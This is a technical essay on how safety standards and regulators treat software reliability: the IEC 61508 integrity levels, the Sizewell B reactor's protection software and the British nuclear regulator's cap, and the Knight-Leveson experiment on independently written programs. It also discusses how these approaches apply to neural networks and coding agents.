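For the hardware, engineers carry the calculation through to the end. Suppose that hidden dangerous failures in the sensor, computer and valve together occur once in 10 million hours on average, and that staff test the whole function once a year. A failure that starts at a random time stays hidden for half a year on average. The function is therefore out of action for about

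10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.00044

of the time, which is just within the target of 0.0005. If the result had been too high, the designers could have arranged more frequent tests or fitted a second valve, then calculated again.

The standard has no such calculation for the program. It has tables of techniques for each stage of development, from writing the requirements to approving later changes, with a mark for each technique at each SIL. "Highly recommended" (HR) means that developers who leave the technique out must explain why and get the assessor's agreement. "Recommended" (R) is weaker. A dash means no recommendation either way. Developers who use a technique marked "not recommended" (NR) must justify that choice to the assessor. These rows come from the 1997 draft:

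| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured programming | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Functional and black-box testing | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Static analysis | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Defensive programming, which checks for implausible values | — | R | HR | HR |
| Formal methods for the software requirements | — | R | R | HR |
| Probabilistic testing | — | R | R | HR |
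| Validating the complete system again after a change | — | R | HR | HR |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | — | NR | NR | NR |

Unlike DO-178B, IEC 61508 names specific methods, although developers may argue for exceptions. Neither standard derives the amount of work at each level from a failure rate. The IEC draft rates a highly recommended technique as more effective than a recommended one, all else being equal, but offers no measurements to support the ranking. It also gives no formula for combining techniques, because too many factors affect the result. According to a note, choosing techniques from the tables does not by itself guarantee the required integrity, and the assessor should consider whether the developers fully understand the methods they use.

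Only one technique in the tables, probabilistic testing with inputs drawn from the distribution expected in use, could measure how often the program fails. The 1997 draft lists it as only "recommended" at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and teams have to explain omitting a technique only if it is highly recommended. A team could therefore develop the software for the pressure vessel without estimating its failure probability.

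Strictly, the standard's method depends on whether a failure is random or systematic, not on whether it occurs in hardware or software. A design mistake in a circuit board is systematic too, so the standard addresses it through design measures rather than a failure rate.

### Systematic capability

Since 2010 the standard has used the term "systematic capability" for the grade that developers earn by following the tables. The grade runs from SC 1 to SC 4 and expresses how much confidence assessors can have in the measures taken against systematic faults. A component with SC 3 is suitable for a SIL 3 function, but one with SC 2 is not suitable on its own. Developers can also earn a grade from a component's record in service, under rules that the third edition extends to SC 3 and SC 4.

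People often confuse the two scales. Suppliers advertise "SIL 3 controllers", but a SIL belongs to a complete safety function, and a controller's supplier does not know how often pressure will rise in the customer's system or how reliable the customer's valve will be. According to a scope note that BSI, the British standards body, posted for comment on the third edition, applying the standard to part of a safety function does not give that part a final SIL. The third edition also clarifies the difference between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability a component has achieved.

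Ladkin discussed the idea on a mailing list for safety engineers in September 2020. He wrote that the standard deliberately attaches no probability to systematic failure, and "finessed" a controversial subject by introducing a grade that is not a number. He thought the general idea was "sort of right". If developers have thoroughly used SPARK, a programming language designed to make proofs about code practical, and compiled the program with verified tools, he thought their product deserved more trust than code from an unsupervised contractor. He was more sceptical about how the standard awards the grade, which he called "check-boxy" because it covers whether a team used formal methods, but not how, why or on what. Olwen (2020) replied that "fudged" was a better word than "finessed", and complained of engineers who ticked the boxes without asking whether the practices suited the job.

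An annex in the 2025 draft of IEC 61508 goes some way beyond checking whether a team used each technique. It relates each technique to the properties it is meant to give the software and ranks how rigorously the team has applied it. The annex is informative, however, so a company can claim compliance without following it.

### A reliability requirement that nobody has to demonstrate

If the program in the pressure-vessel example fails to respond, the shutdown function fails even if the sensor and valve work. The program's failure probability therefore cannot be higher than the one permitted for the whole function. The function's SIL also applies to other code on the same computer, unless the developers can show that the code is sufficiently separate. Ladkin and Littlewood object that nobody has to demonstrate that software meets the reliability requirement it inherits from the function. They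 thought such demonstrations should be routine, but they knew of very few projects that had adequately demonstrated the inherited reliability to an assessor.

The hardware accounts for 0.00044 of the permitted 0.0005, which leaves about 0.00006 for the program. By the rule for failure-free tests, testers would need about 50,000 demands without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the program meets that figure. The standard compares only the hardware result with the target, so in effect it counts the program's contribution as zero.

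Ladkin and Littlewood also found the term "software safety integrity" confusing, because its definition covers only failures in a dangerous mode. Suppose a faulty sensor briefly reports a temperature spike in a reactor that is running normally, and the program fails to open the relief valve. Nothing dangerous follows, so the definition excludes this failure. But the program still didn't do what it was meant to do, so anyone estimating its reliability should count the failure.

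In the introduction to the 2025 draft, the IEC replies that the probability of systematic failure "cannot in general be quantified", so the standard relies on practices based on industry experience and judgement. A company that meets all the requirements may nevertheless claim that the function achieves its target failure measure.

For functions that run continuously, testing could not provide an honest failure rate. At SIL 3, 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years for a single copy of the software. The lack of a measured number is much harder to excuse for functions that act on demand, where the equivalent test at SIL 3 takes only about 3,000 demands. The standard lets developers claim a number if they follow a list of practices, without any data connecting the two. It would have been more consistent to admit that the software's failure probability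 was unknown.

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper to replace a short annex on statistics that they considered sparse and sometimes misleading. The IEC's 2025 draft of Part 7, which describes the techniques, includes a revised annex with tables of the failure-free demands and hours needed for a given level of confidence. The annex is only guidance and covers software already in service, so a team writing a new program can still choose not to estimate its failure probability.

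### What the standard says about artificial intelligence

The 1997 draft lists artificial intelligence in its table on software architecture, among measures that help a running program cope with faults. It makes no recommendation about AI at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at the three higher levels. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, says the 2010 edition kept those marks and interprets the row as guidance against using AI at all above SIL 1.

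That reading is too broad, because the row concerns AI that corrects faults inside a safety system, not a trained network that performs the safety function itself. "Not recommended" is also not a ban, since a developer can still try to persuade the assessor. The next row in the 1997 table, on programs that reconfigure themselves while running, has the same marks. A likely reason for both is that the system could behave in ways nobody had tested before it went into service.

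The row also dates from a time when the term covered different technology. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) recounts that symbolic AI made considerable progress through the 1980s with programs that reasoned from explicit rules. Ladkin considers such software mostly suitable for ordinary verification and machine-learned software unsuitable, a distinction the old row did not make.

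IEC 61508's entry on AI fault correction seems to be being dropped. In the 2025 draft of Part 7, its former place between "graceful degradation" and "dynamic reconfiguration" is marked "Not Used". The IEC's 2025 draft of the definitions instead sorts AI into three "software technology classes" by how far existing safety standards can deal with the technology. According to BSI's text of the draft scope, the general part applies to class I, and to class II in combination with a separate ISO/IEC document. BSI's text for the software part is inconsistent with this because it also includes class III. In either case, the new edition adds little of its own on AI because it leaves the requirements to outside guidance.

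### A learned shutdown function

If the company replaces the fixed pressure limit with a small neural network, trained to recognise a runaway reaction from several temperature and pressure readings, the allocation works as before. The vessel is just as dangerous, the pressure still rises once in ten years, and the company will still tolerate only 5 accidents in 100,000 years. The network must therefore be part of a function that fails at most once in 2,000 demands, and a relief valve would make this requirement less strict, as it did for the written program. The hardware calculation also carries over. According to a note in the draft scope of the general part, the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs software of any of the three classes.

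This depends on the network having one defined function, with a known hazard and an action that makes the plant safe. A general-purpose agent has no such fixed function, so the engineers would have no demand rate or tolerable accident rate to put into the equation.

Even for a narrow network, the calculation can go wrong if the learned component helps to create the demands. Suppose the company also lets a network control the reactor in normal operation, and its mistakes cause a dangerous rise in pressure once a month. The shutdown function now belongs in the right-hand column of the SIL table, because the plant needs it more than once a year. The tolerable accident rate of 0.00005 a year is about 6 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, so the function must now meet SIL 4 instead of SIL 3, although the function itself hasn't changed. Retraining the controller could change the demand rate again.

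The engineers cannot avoid this by assuming that the controller is good. If they rely on it to fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, they are claiming SIL 1 performance and would have to treat the controller as safety equipment. This rule is useful for learned controllers because it limits how much credit they can get without an assessment. The plant's records would still have to show that the controller fails dangerously no more than once in 100,000 hours.

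The technique tables suit learned systems much less well. Structured programming and defensive programming apply to the code that runs the network, but not to what the network has learned. Ladkin points out that the standard's techniques do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings cannot be analysed. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, gives a similar reason, that a deep-learning system is too complex for anyone to describe in full.

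The 1997 draft requires developers to verify that application data have correct values, and to protect adjustable parameters against erroneous or unreasonable ones. A developer might argue that these rules cover a network's weights, because weights are data. An engineer can check a pressure limit of 8 bar against the strength of the vessel, but no comparable check exists for a single weight in a network.

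For written code, the tables record what experienced engineers had found useful, although nobody had measured how useful. That experience does not extend to trained networks. A team could follow every applicable row and still produce a network that misses one runaway reaction in ten because of gaps in its training data. A new table could list better practices for collecting data and training, but it would support a numerical claim no better than the old one unless somebody compared those practices with observed failures.

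Some rows in the tables remain useful, mainly those on testing and change control. At SIL 1, the tables let a team re-check only the modules that changed instead of validating the complete system again. A retrained network has no unchanged modules, so the whole system needs validation at every SIL.

Probabilistic testing also becomes more important. A computer could quickly run the 50,000 simulated demands through a small, frozen network, so the company could try to demonstrate the inherited reliability, which the standard never required it to demonstrate for the written program. Ladkin notes that such statistical methods remain controversial for safety-related software. The main difficulty here is that the pressure rises only once in ten years, so the company has very few real cases from which to build the simulation. If it also trained the network on that simulator, the network may have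 learned the simulator's mistakes, and more tests on the same simulator would not reveal them.

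## The Sizewell B reactor and a limit on what its software could be credited with

British nuclear inspectors set a stricter limit than IEC 61508 did on the reliability anyone could claim for a computer-based safety system, and they demanded evidence about the software itself. Their rules owe much to the assessment of Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk and the first in Britain to use software in its main emergency shutdown system. The operator, Nuclear Electric, needed the consent of the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, whose work the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has since taken over.

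### Two systems to stop one reactor

The primary protection system monitors signals such as neutron flux, coolant flow and water level. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* explains that when a signal passes its limit, the system drops the control rods into the reactor, shuts off the turbines and starts extra cooling.

The system has four redundant channels, and each protective action requires votes from two of them (Betts and Welbourne, 1992, *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*). One faulty channel therefore cannot shut the reactor down, and if two channels fail to respond, the other two can still shut it down. Voting protects well against random hardware failures, but not against a mistake in a program that all four channels run.

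Sizewell B also has a secondary protection system, with four channels and the same voting as the primary system but no computers. A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989). The secondary system would therefore not back up the computers against the rarest faults.

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, gives the reliability figures. Together, the two systems had to fail on no more than one demand in 10 million. The primary system typically accounted for 10⁻³ of this and the secondary for 10⁻⁴:

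10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷.

The case therefore relied on the software-based primary system to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands and set the simpler secondary system a target of no more than once in 10,000. Rare faults could be left to the primary system alone. Suppose one kind of fault happens once a year and both systems protect against it, while another happens once in 10,000 years and only the primary system protects against it. Each kind then leads to an accident about once in 10 million years.

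Multiplying the two probabilities again assumes that the systems fail independently. ONR explains that the justification relied on the secondary system being simple and hardware-based.

### What the inspectorate demanded, and what the critics said

Nuclear Electric planned to load fuel in December 1993 (Hansard, 1990), but first it needed the inspectorate to approve the safety case for the complete protection system. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

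*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group for the government's nuclear safety advisers, explains that no analysis could predict how often software would fail. The inspectorate also did not think that testing was proven enough to establish the failure rate, so it could not simply ask for a reliability calculation. It used a "special case procedure", reserved for equipment that the usual methods could not justify. The operator had to offer several kinds of evidence, including compliance with international standards, requirements that reviewers could trace into the design, and an independent examination of the finished product. A minister summarised the demands in Hansard as excellence of production, independent design assessment and comprehensive testing.

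In January 1993 the British Computer Society published an open letter to the inspectorate. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reported its main objections. The program was 100,000 lines long, and the society thought it unsatisfactory to depend on every item in it. The society also saw gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, so some errors might remain. It suggested upgrading the secondary system. Roy White, Nuclear Electric's control and instrumentation manager, called the letter very positive but said the reactor's overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

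White was right about the arithmetic, since a system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands need not be perfect. His reply was weaker for the rare faults that only the primary system covered, because the operator still had to show that the software met its target for those faults. According to Hansard (1993), the inspectorate replied that the letter raised no new safety issues.

### Checking the code again

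The American company Westinghouse supplied the software. Its programmers wrote most of it in PL/M-86, a language for Intel processors, from English-language requirements and logic diagrams. Nuclear Electric then had the finished code analysed a second time. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, refers to MALPAS, a set of static analysis tools. In his slides, Wilson describes MALPAS as intended to "prove" that software is correct, and he puts the word in quotation marks.

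The analysts also had to consider whether the reactor would run the code they had examined. The processors read their instructions from memory chips called PROMs, and an error in translating the source code could have put something into the chips that was not in the original. Ward cites a 1992 paper in which Pavey and Winsborrow of Nuclear Electric demonstrated that the source code and PROM contents were equivalent. ONR still expects a similar check on the most important safety systems.

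Dynamic testing, in which testers run the system and check its responses, provided another kind of evidence. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008) cites dynamic testing and MALPAS at Sizewell B as examples of methods for independent assessors. Under that guidance, assessors should use different techniques from the supplier's where practicable.

The reactor started up in the mid-1990s. Littlewood and colleagues judged that recent British experience had been very expensive for "the rather modest integrity that was accepted". They thought that computers had performed well in safety-critical work generally, but that there was far too little operating experience to conclude that any of these systems was free of dangerous design faults.

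### The cap

British regulators now work with two rules that reflect this experience. The first is that no single computer-based safety system may be credited with a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴, whereas IEC 61508 allows claims down to 10⁻⁵. A claim of 10⁻⁴ also takes more work to justify, because it falls on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, and ONR expects developers to use the techniques for SIL 4.

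| Importance of the system | Techniques ONR initially expects | Claim ONR would initially accept | Best claim with stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (highest) | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Class 2 | SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| Class 3 | SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

ONR gives a computer almost no credit without a robust justification. It starts by assuming a failure probability of about 0.3, and any better claim requires evidence under the second rule. ONR also warns inspectors about operators who combine several small claims. Three minor systems, each credited with a failure probability of 0.3, would appear to reduce the risk by a factor of about 37, although the same kind of software mistake might disable them all. Operators should normally claim a combined failure probability no lower than about 0.1 for such systems.

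The cap is a judgement about what "current techniques" can support, and nobody has derived it from failure data. The 1998 study group endorsed a limit of 10⁻⁵ for redundant channels running identical software, but added that the claim might need to be more modest, and elsewhere called 10⁻⁴ the present limit. ONR has kept 10⁻⁴ in its guides since at least 2008, but says it would consider a case for a lower figure if software engineering improved.

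A feasible number of failure-free tests can support a figure of 10⁻⁴. If a plant needs 10⁻⁷, better programming cannot supply the remaining factor of 1,000, and ONR expects it to come from a simple hardware-based system. One reason, given by Littlewood and colleagues, is that only an extremely simple design can plausibly be free of some kinds of logical fault, which resembles the argument from possible perfection. ONR may accept a second computer as a special case, but it considers the independence of two complex computer systems an open question, and experiments on separately written programs help explain why.

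### Two legs

The second rule is that the case for a computer-based system must have two "legs". One is production excellence, a demonstration that the developers followed good practice from the specification to the commissioned system. The other is independent confidence-building measures, in which people unconnected with the supplier examine the final product. In 2008 ONR wanted these people to have their own budget and a route to the operating company's main board.

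If the assessment of production finds a weakness, such as missing tests, the operator must do extra work to compensate. This work does not count as independent checking unless the assessors repeat it in a suitably different way. ONR can ask less of one leg if the other is stronger, but it insists that "both legs need to be sound".

If the independent assessors find a significant number of faults, the operator must not only correct them but also re-examine how the supplier produced the software, look for similar errors elsewhere and repeat enough of the independent checks. A process that let those faults through has probably let through others. A good result in the second leg therefore provides some evidence about the first, which a list of completed techniques does not provide.

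It is less clear how much confidence two legs justify. The study group welcomed the approach but wanted research on how to combine different kinds of evidence and how far one depends on another. For example, if the suppliers and the assessors both work from a specification that omits a hazard, both legs may look sound. ONR also asks the assessors to question the specification, but they may overlook the same things as the suppliers.

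### Devices with hidden code

Nuclear operators increasingly buy smart devices, ONR's term for equipment such as relays, sensors and valve controllers that contain small computers. The user can adjust a few settings but cannot change the program, and the manufacturer may refuse to disclose it. ONR still applies both legs. For the first, assessors usually compare the manufacturer's development process with IEC 61508. For the second, the operator must make reasonable efforts to obtain the source code. If those efforts fail, extra testing may replace code analysis, at least for the less important classes.

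Kuball's *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (2024) describes how EDF Energy, which operates Britain's nuclear power stations, does this. For a set of motor-protection relays, statistical tests based on their expected use and some less formal tests cost about £50,000 to £70,000 and supported a claim that the probability of failure was below 10⁻². A replacement valve controller was harder to assess because access to its development records was restricted. EDF ran it on simulated pressure changes and compared its responses with those of a model and of the old controller. The tests revealed a wrong setting, which the engineers had chosen without knowing how the controller's internal algorithm worked.

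Another device had to raise an alarm if a strain reading changed by more than 60 units in seven seconds. EDF ran more than 3,000 tests of about a minute each, inserting faults such as a broken wire or a loss of power into roughly a tenth of them. The device missed some changes just beyond the limit because an undocumented feature rounded the time interval down to the nearest five seconds. If the device then looked for the same 60-unit change in five seconds, a steady rise of 61 units in seven would count as only about 44 and raise no alarm. EDF changed the settings and ran a fresh set of tests, with no failures.

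These examples come from the company that did the testing, and all of them ended well. They still show that testers can find serious problems in a device whose code they cannot read, if they know exactly what the device should do.

### Applying the rules to a neural network

An inspector can cap the reliability credited to a component without understanding how it works, so the method suits an opaque neural network. The learned shutdown function for the chemical reactor vessel had to fail no more than once in 2,000 demands. If the network is credited with a failure probability of 0.1, the other protection may fail at most once in 200 demands. With ONR's starting figure of 0.3, that limit becomes once in 600.

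The cap limits what the company may claim but doesn't ensure that the network is that good. If the network misses half of all runaway reactions, even a claim of 0.3 would be too optimistic. The company would still need test evidence, although a claim of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires only about 30 representative demands without a failure. The other protection must also work when the network fails, so the two should not depend on the same pressure sensor.

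The vessel also has a safe state, because cutting off the feed stops the reaction from getting worse. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so a second system would have to keep it flying. A general-purpose agent has no fixed function for the cap to apply to, and in many tasks it has no safe state. Stopping it halfway through a task may leave a database half changed or a payment already sent. A cap is therefore useful for a narrow network with an independent backup, but it gives little protection for an agent unless separate equipment can block the actions that would cause harm.

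The two legs transfer less easily, even to a narrow network. Independent testing still works, as it does for devices with hidden code, if the assessors collect their own data. Change control also still works, since Littlewood and colleagues already regarded recalibration data as "just another form of software". But the second leg is supposed to find no significant faults, and a network that is right 99% of the time will show faults in any large test. Having the developers re-examine their process would not remove them all, so the assessors would have to judge an error rate instead. The first leg also has no long-established good practice for networks to appeal to.

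### What nuclear regulators have said about AI

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators published a joint paper on AI (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). They set out high-level principles, which they say are neither requirements nor guidance. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that the paper considers how to manage AI according to the consequences of a failure and how much the system does on its own. The regulators also discuss human factors, the life cycle of AI systems and how to add AI to existing plants.

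ONR then commissioned the consultancy Adelard to plan the research needed for regulation. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) includes a case much like Sizewell B, in which an AI system can shut down equipment and a conventional system or an operator provides the backup. Adelard classes this as a use whose risks the surrounding system can keep to an acceptable level. The AI would still need some assurance, because each false alarm would cause an outage.

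Adelard grades risk by how a failure would affect safety and how easily other equipment or people could detect it. It leaves out the frequency of failure because this may be hard to determine for AI, especially on inputs unlike the training data. This difficulty is a good reason for a cap, but it also makes the cap hard to set. For the most critical uses, Adelard warns that the necessary restrictions could remove any advantage over conventional equipment. It also suggests considering more detailed safety arguments in place of the two legs.

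ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (spring 2026) reports on seven months of discussions with industry and other regulators about two proposed uses of AI. It found no fundamental conflict between the proposals and existing regulation, but it is not a formal regulatory position. It also summarises research that had found no suitable way to assure the safety of AI where failure would have significant consequences. The same research concluded that AI could work in a wide range of nuclear applications if operators combined it with other technology.

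One proposal would use a network to inspect X-ray-type images of welds. A radiographer would review every weld in which the network found a serious defect, but only a sample of those it cleared. The target is to detect 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence. Correctly identifying all of about 30 defective welds would be enough to show this, but ONR notes that defects are scarce because manufacturing quality is high. The human check is also weakest for missed defects, which are the most serious mistakes, because they would be among the welds that are only sampled.

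The other proposal covers nuclear waste and includes a network that picks out particular items for sorting. The network currently finds about 80% of them, whereas the existing manual process has sent no waste to the wrong place. A separate gamma detector, which does not use AI, would check the radioactivity of the items the network picks out. The detector is a sound check for items picked out wrongly, but the items the network misses would need another check.

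Other regulators are at a similar stage. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, April 2026) reported on an international exercise that used a mock safety case to examine AI for monitoring nuclear plants in real time. Adelard expects the first AI components to be accepted in low-integrity uses within one to five years, and in critical systems later, in three to ten years.

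## The Knight-Leveson experiment on independently written programs

An operator who cannot claim enough reliability for one computer might add a second that runs different software. This is a form of diverse redundancy, in which two or more differently designed components do the same job so that one design mistake does not make them all fail. The best-known form for software is N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed in the late 1970s. Separate teams write several programs from one specification, all the programs process the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority answer.

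Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, show why this was attractive. Suppose that three versions each fail on one input in a million. The voter goes wrong only if at least two of them fail on the same input. There are three possible pairs, so if the failures are independent the probability is about

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹²,

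or three in a trillion. Three million failure-free tests would support the figure for each version, whereas nobody could run enough tests to support the figure for the voted system directly. Some advocates also hoped to save money, because each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One even suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

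*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large-scale test of the independence assumption. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read up to 100 radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fitted inside a circle of a given radius, and then decided whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier study had used the same problem, so Knight and Leveson could remove ambiguities from the specification before handing it out.

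The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the work with each other. Each student received 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests differed for each program, because a common set might have removed shared mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared all 241 results for each input with those of a 28th, heavily tested program. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If one happened every ten minutes, a million would correspond to about 20 years of service.

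The individual programs were reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.0007. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 inputs with multiple failures. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

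Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Faults found in only one program were often slips, such as typing the wrong array index. The shared ones were subtler. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle they were using could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed on every input where the second did.

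Shared faults appeared across both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. A follow-up paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), reports that some of the programs that failed together had apparently unrelated mistakes in different parts of the code, which happened to affect the same inputs.

### The dispute with the method's defenders

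Avizienis and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the Virginia and Irvine students had followed a "casual programming process", that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also pointed to a later UCLA study, in which teams wrote six versions in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

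In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults cannot show how often programs fail together, because a voter compares outputs rather than faults. They added that the UCLA researchers had not published the analysis that could show this. The students had tested their programs before the acceptance tests, and the programs failed far less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. Knight and Leveson also thought the critics' argument about specifications was backwards. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the versions more alike.

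The critics had a stronger case about scale, because the programs were only a few hundred lines long and students had written them. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to this one application for that reason. The best reply to the critics was a NASA experiment that used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part, and the NASA group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

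Voting reduced failures in both experiments. In the 1986 experiment, the average three-version system failed on 0.00004 of inputs, about 18 times less often than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million, more than 600 times lower than for a single program. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002, a 30-fold improvement that was perhaps half of what independence would have given. The shortfall therefore varied a great deal, and a company could not have assumed that the shortfall measured on one project would apply to another.

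### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Two NASA researchers had already explained how teams that never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. They imagine the whole population of programmers who might write the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of them whose programs would fail on it. If a company picks two programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs in use gives

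P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the answer if the programs fail independently. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for any real problem. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other program is also more likely to fail.

For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version fails on a tenth of these, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.001 of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. But both fail on a hundredth of the hard inputs, which is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of all inputs, or 100 times as often.

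With three versions, the chance that at least two fail on a hard input is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The voted system therefore fails on 0.00028 of all inputs, so voting still cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 3.6. The table compares this case with three others in which each version also fails on 0.001 of inputs overall.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a version fails on a hard input | Two versions fail together | Majority of three fails | Effect of voting |
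|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 333 times fewer failures |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00028 | 3.6 times fewer |
| 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | No change |
| 0.125% | 0.8 | 0.0008 | 0.00112 | 12% more failures |

In the last row, most programmers get the hard inputs wrong, so their versions usually outvote any that are right. A tester who measured only the failure rate of single versions could not tell these four cases apart.

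Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams come from the same population and may work as they like. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if a manager forces the teams to use different methods. An input that is hard under method A may be easy under method B, so each method has its own θ, and

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

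The covariance can be negative, and the versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. If the 1% of inputs that are hard under method A don't overlap with the 1% that are hard under method B, versions built with the two methods never fail together. This is a good reason to choose different algorithms or sensors deliberately instead of hoping that isolated teams will differ. However, the manager has to know which inputs each method makes hard, and the teams usually learn this only when their programs fail. For some systems that need only one working version, Littlewood and Miller could calculate the best way to distribute the methods among the versions. For two-out-of-three voting, they found no simple rule free of conditions that nobody could check in practice.

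### A hundred years without a coincident failure

Even a long test may not show whether a manufacturer's own versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, a voted system of three fails about 3 times in 10 billion hours. But suppose two versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably not include a single coincident failure, so the manufacturer might conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

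The formula for the whole system's failure rate directly includes the chance of two versions failing together. The manufacturer cannot calculate that chance from larger numbers that are easier to measure unless it already assumes independence. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, the manufacturer would have to show that coincident failures are at least that rare, which takes as much testing as measuring the system's failure rate directly. An experiment like Knight and Leveson's can therefore disprove independence at moderate failure rates, but no feasible experiment can confirm it at the rates that aviation requires.

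### Dissimilar computers in airliners

Aircraft manufacturers adopted diverse software anyway, mostly in a form that depends less on voting. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, in which two different programs ran on different microprocessors. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold for a set time, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs in a similar way for signalling around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. If just one program is wrong, the disagreement puts the system into a safe state, so the comparison fails to protect only if both programs give nearly the same wrong answer.

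An aircraft cannot do without its main flight controls, so the A320 needed backups for the computers that operate them. It has five main flight control computers of two types, which different companies built around different processors. Each computer has a control channel and a monitoring channel that run different software, so there are four programs in all. If the two channels disagree, the computer shuts down and another takes over. The pilots can also control the rudder and the trim of the horizontal tail mechanically.

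Boeing used less software diversity in the 777. Each of the plane's three primary flight computers contains three different processors, and Boeing used a different compiler for each processor. This protects against mistakes in a processor or a compiler, but the source code is the same throughout. Boeing had originally planned to use separate software teams. The teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that Boeing considered their independence lost and decided to put its effort into one program.

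Regulators gave no numerical credit for design diversity. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reported clear evidence that diversity brought some increase in reliability, but no agreement on how much. DO-178B likewise says that the protection from dissimilar software is not usually measurable. It treats such software mainly as additional protection once each version has met the objectives for its level, and a developer may reduce verification only if the safety assessment supports this.

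ARP4754A (2010), the aviation industry's later guidance on developing whole systems, makes a more definite concession. A manufacturer may develop two independently developed items to Level B instead of Level A if both would have to fail to cause a catastrophe. This concession is modest compared with multiplying two failure probabilities, which British inspectors allowed at Sizewell B because the second system contained no software.

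### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

N-version programming was limited to a few critical systems because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, several versions cost several times as much as one. Language models have largely removed this obstacle. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. The study gave the original specification to 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each for one program each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

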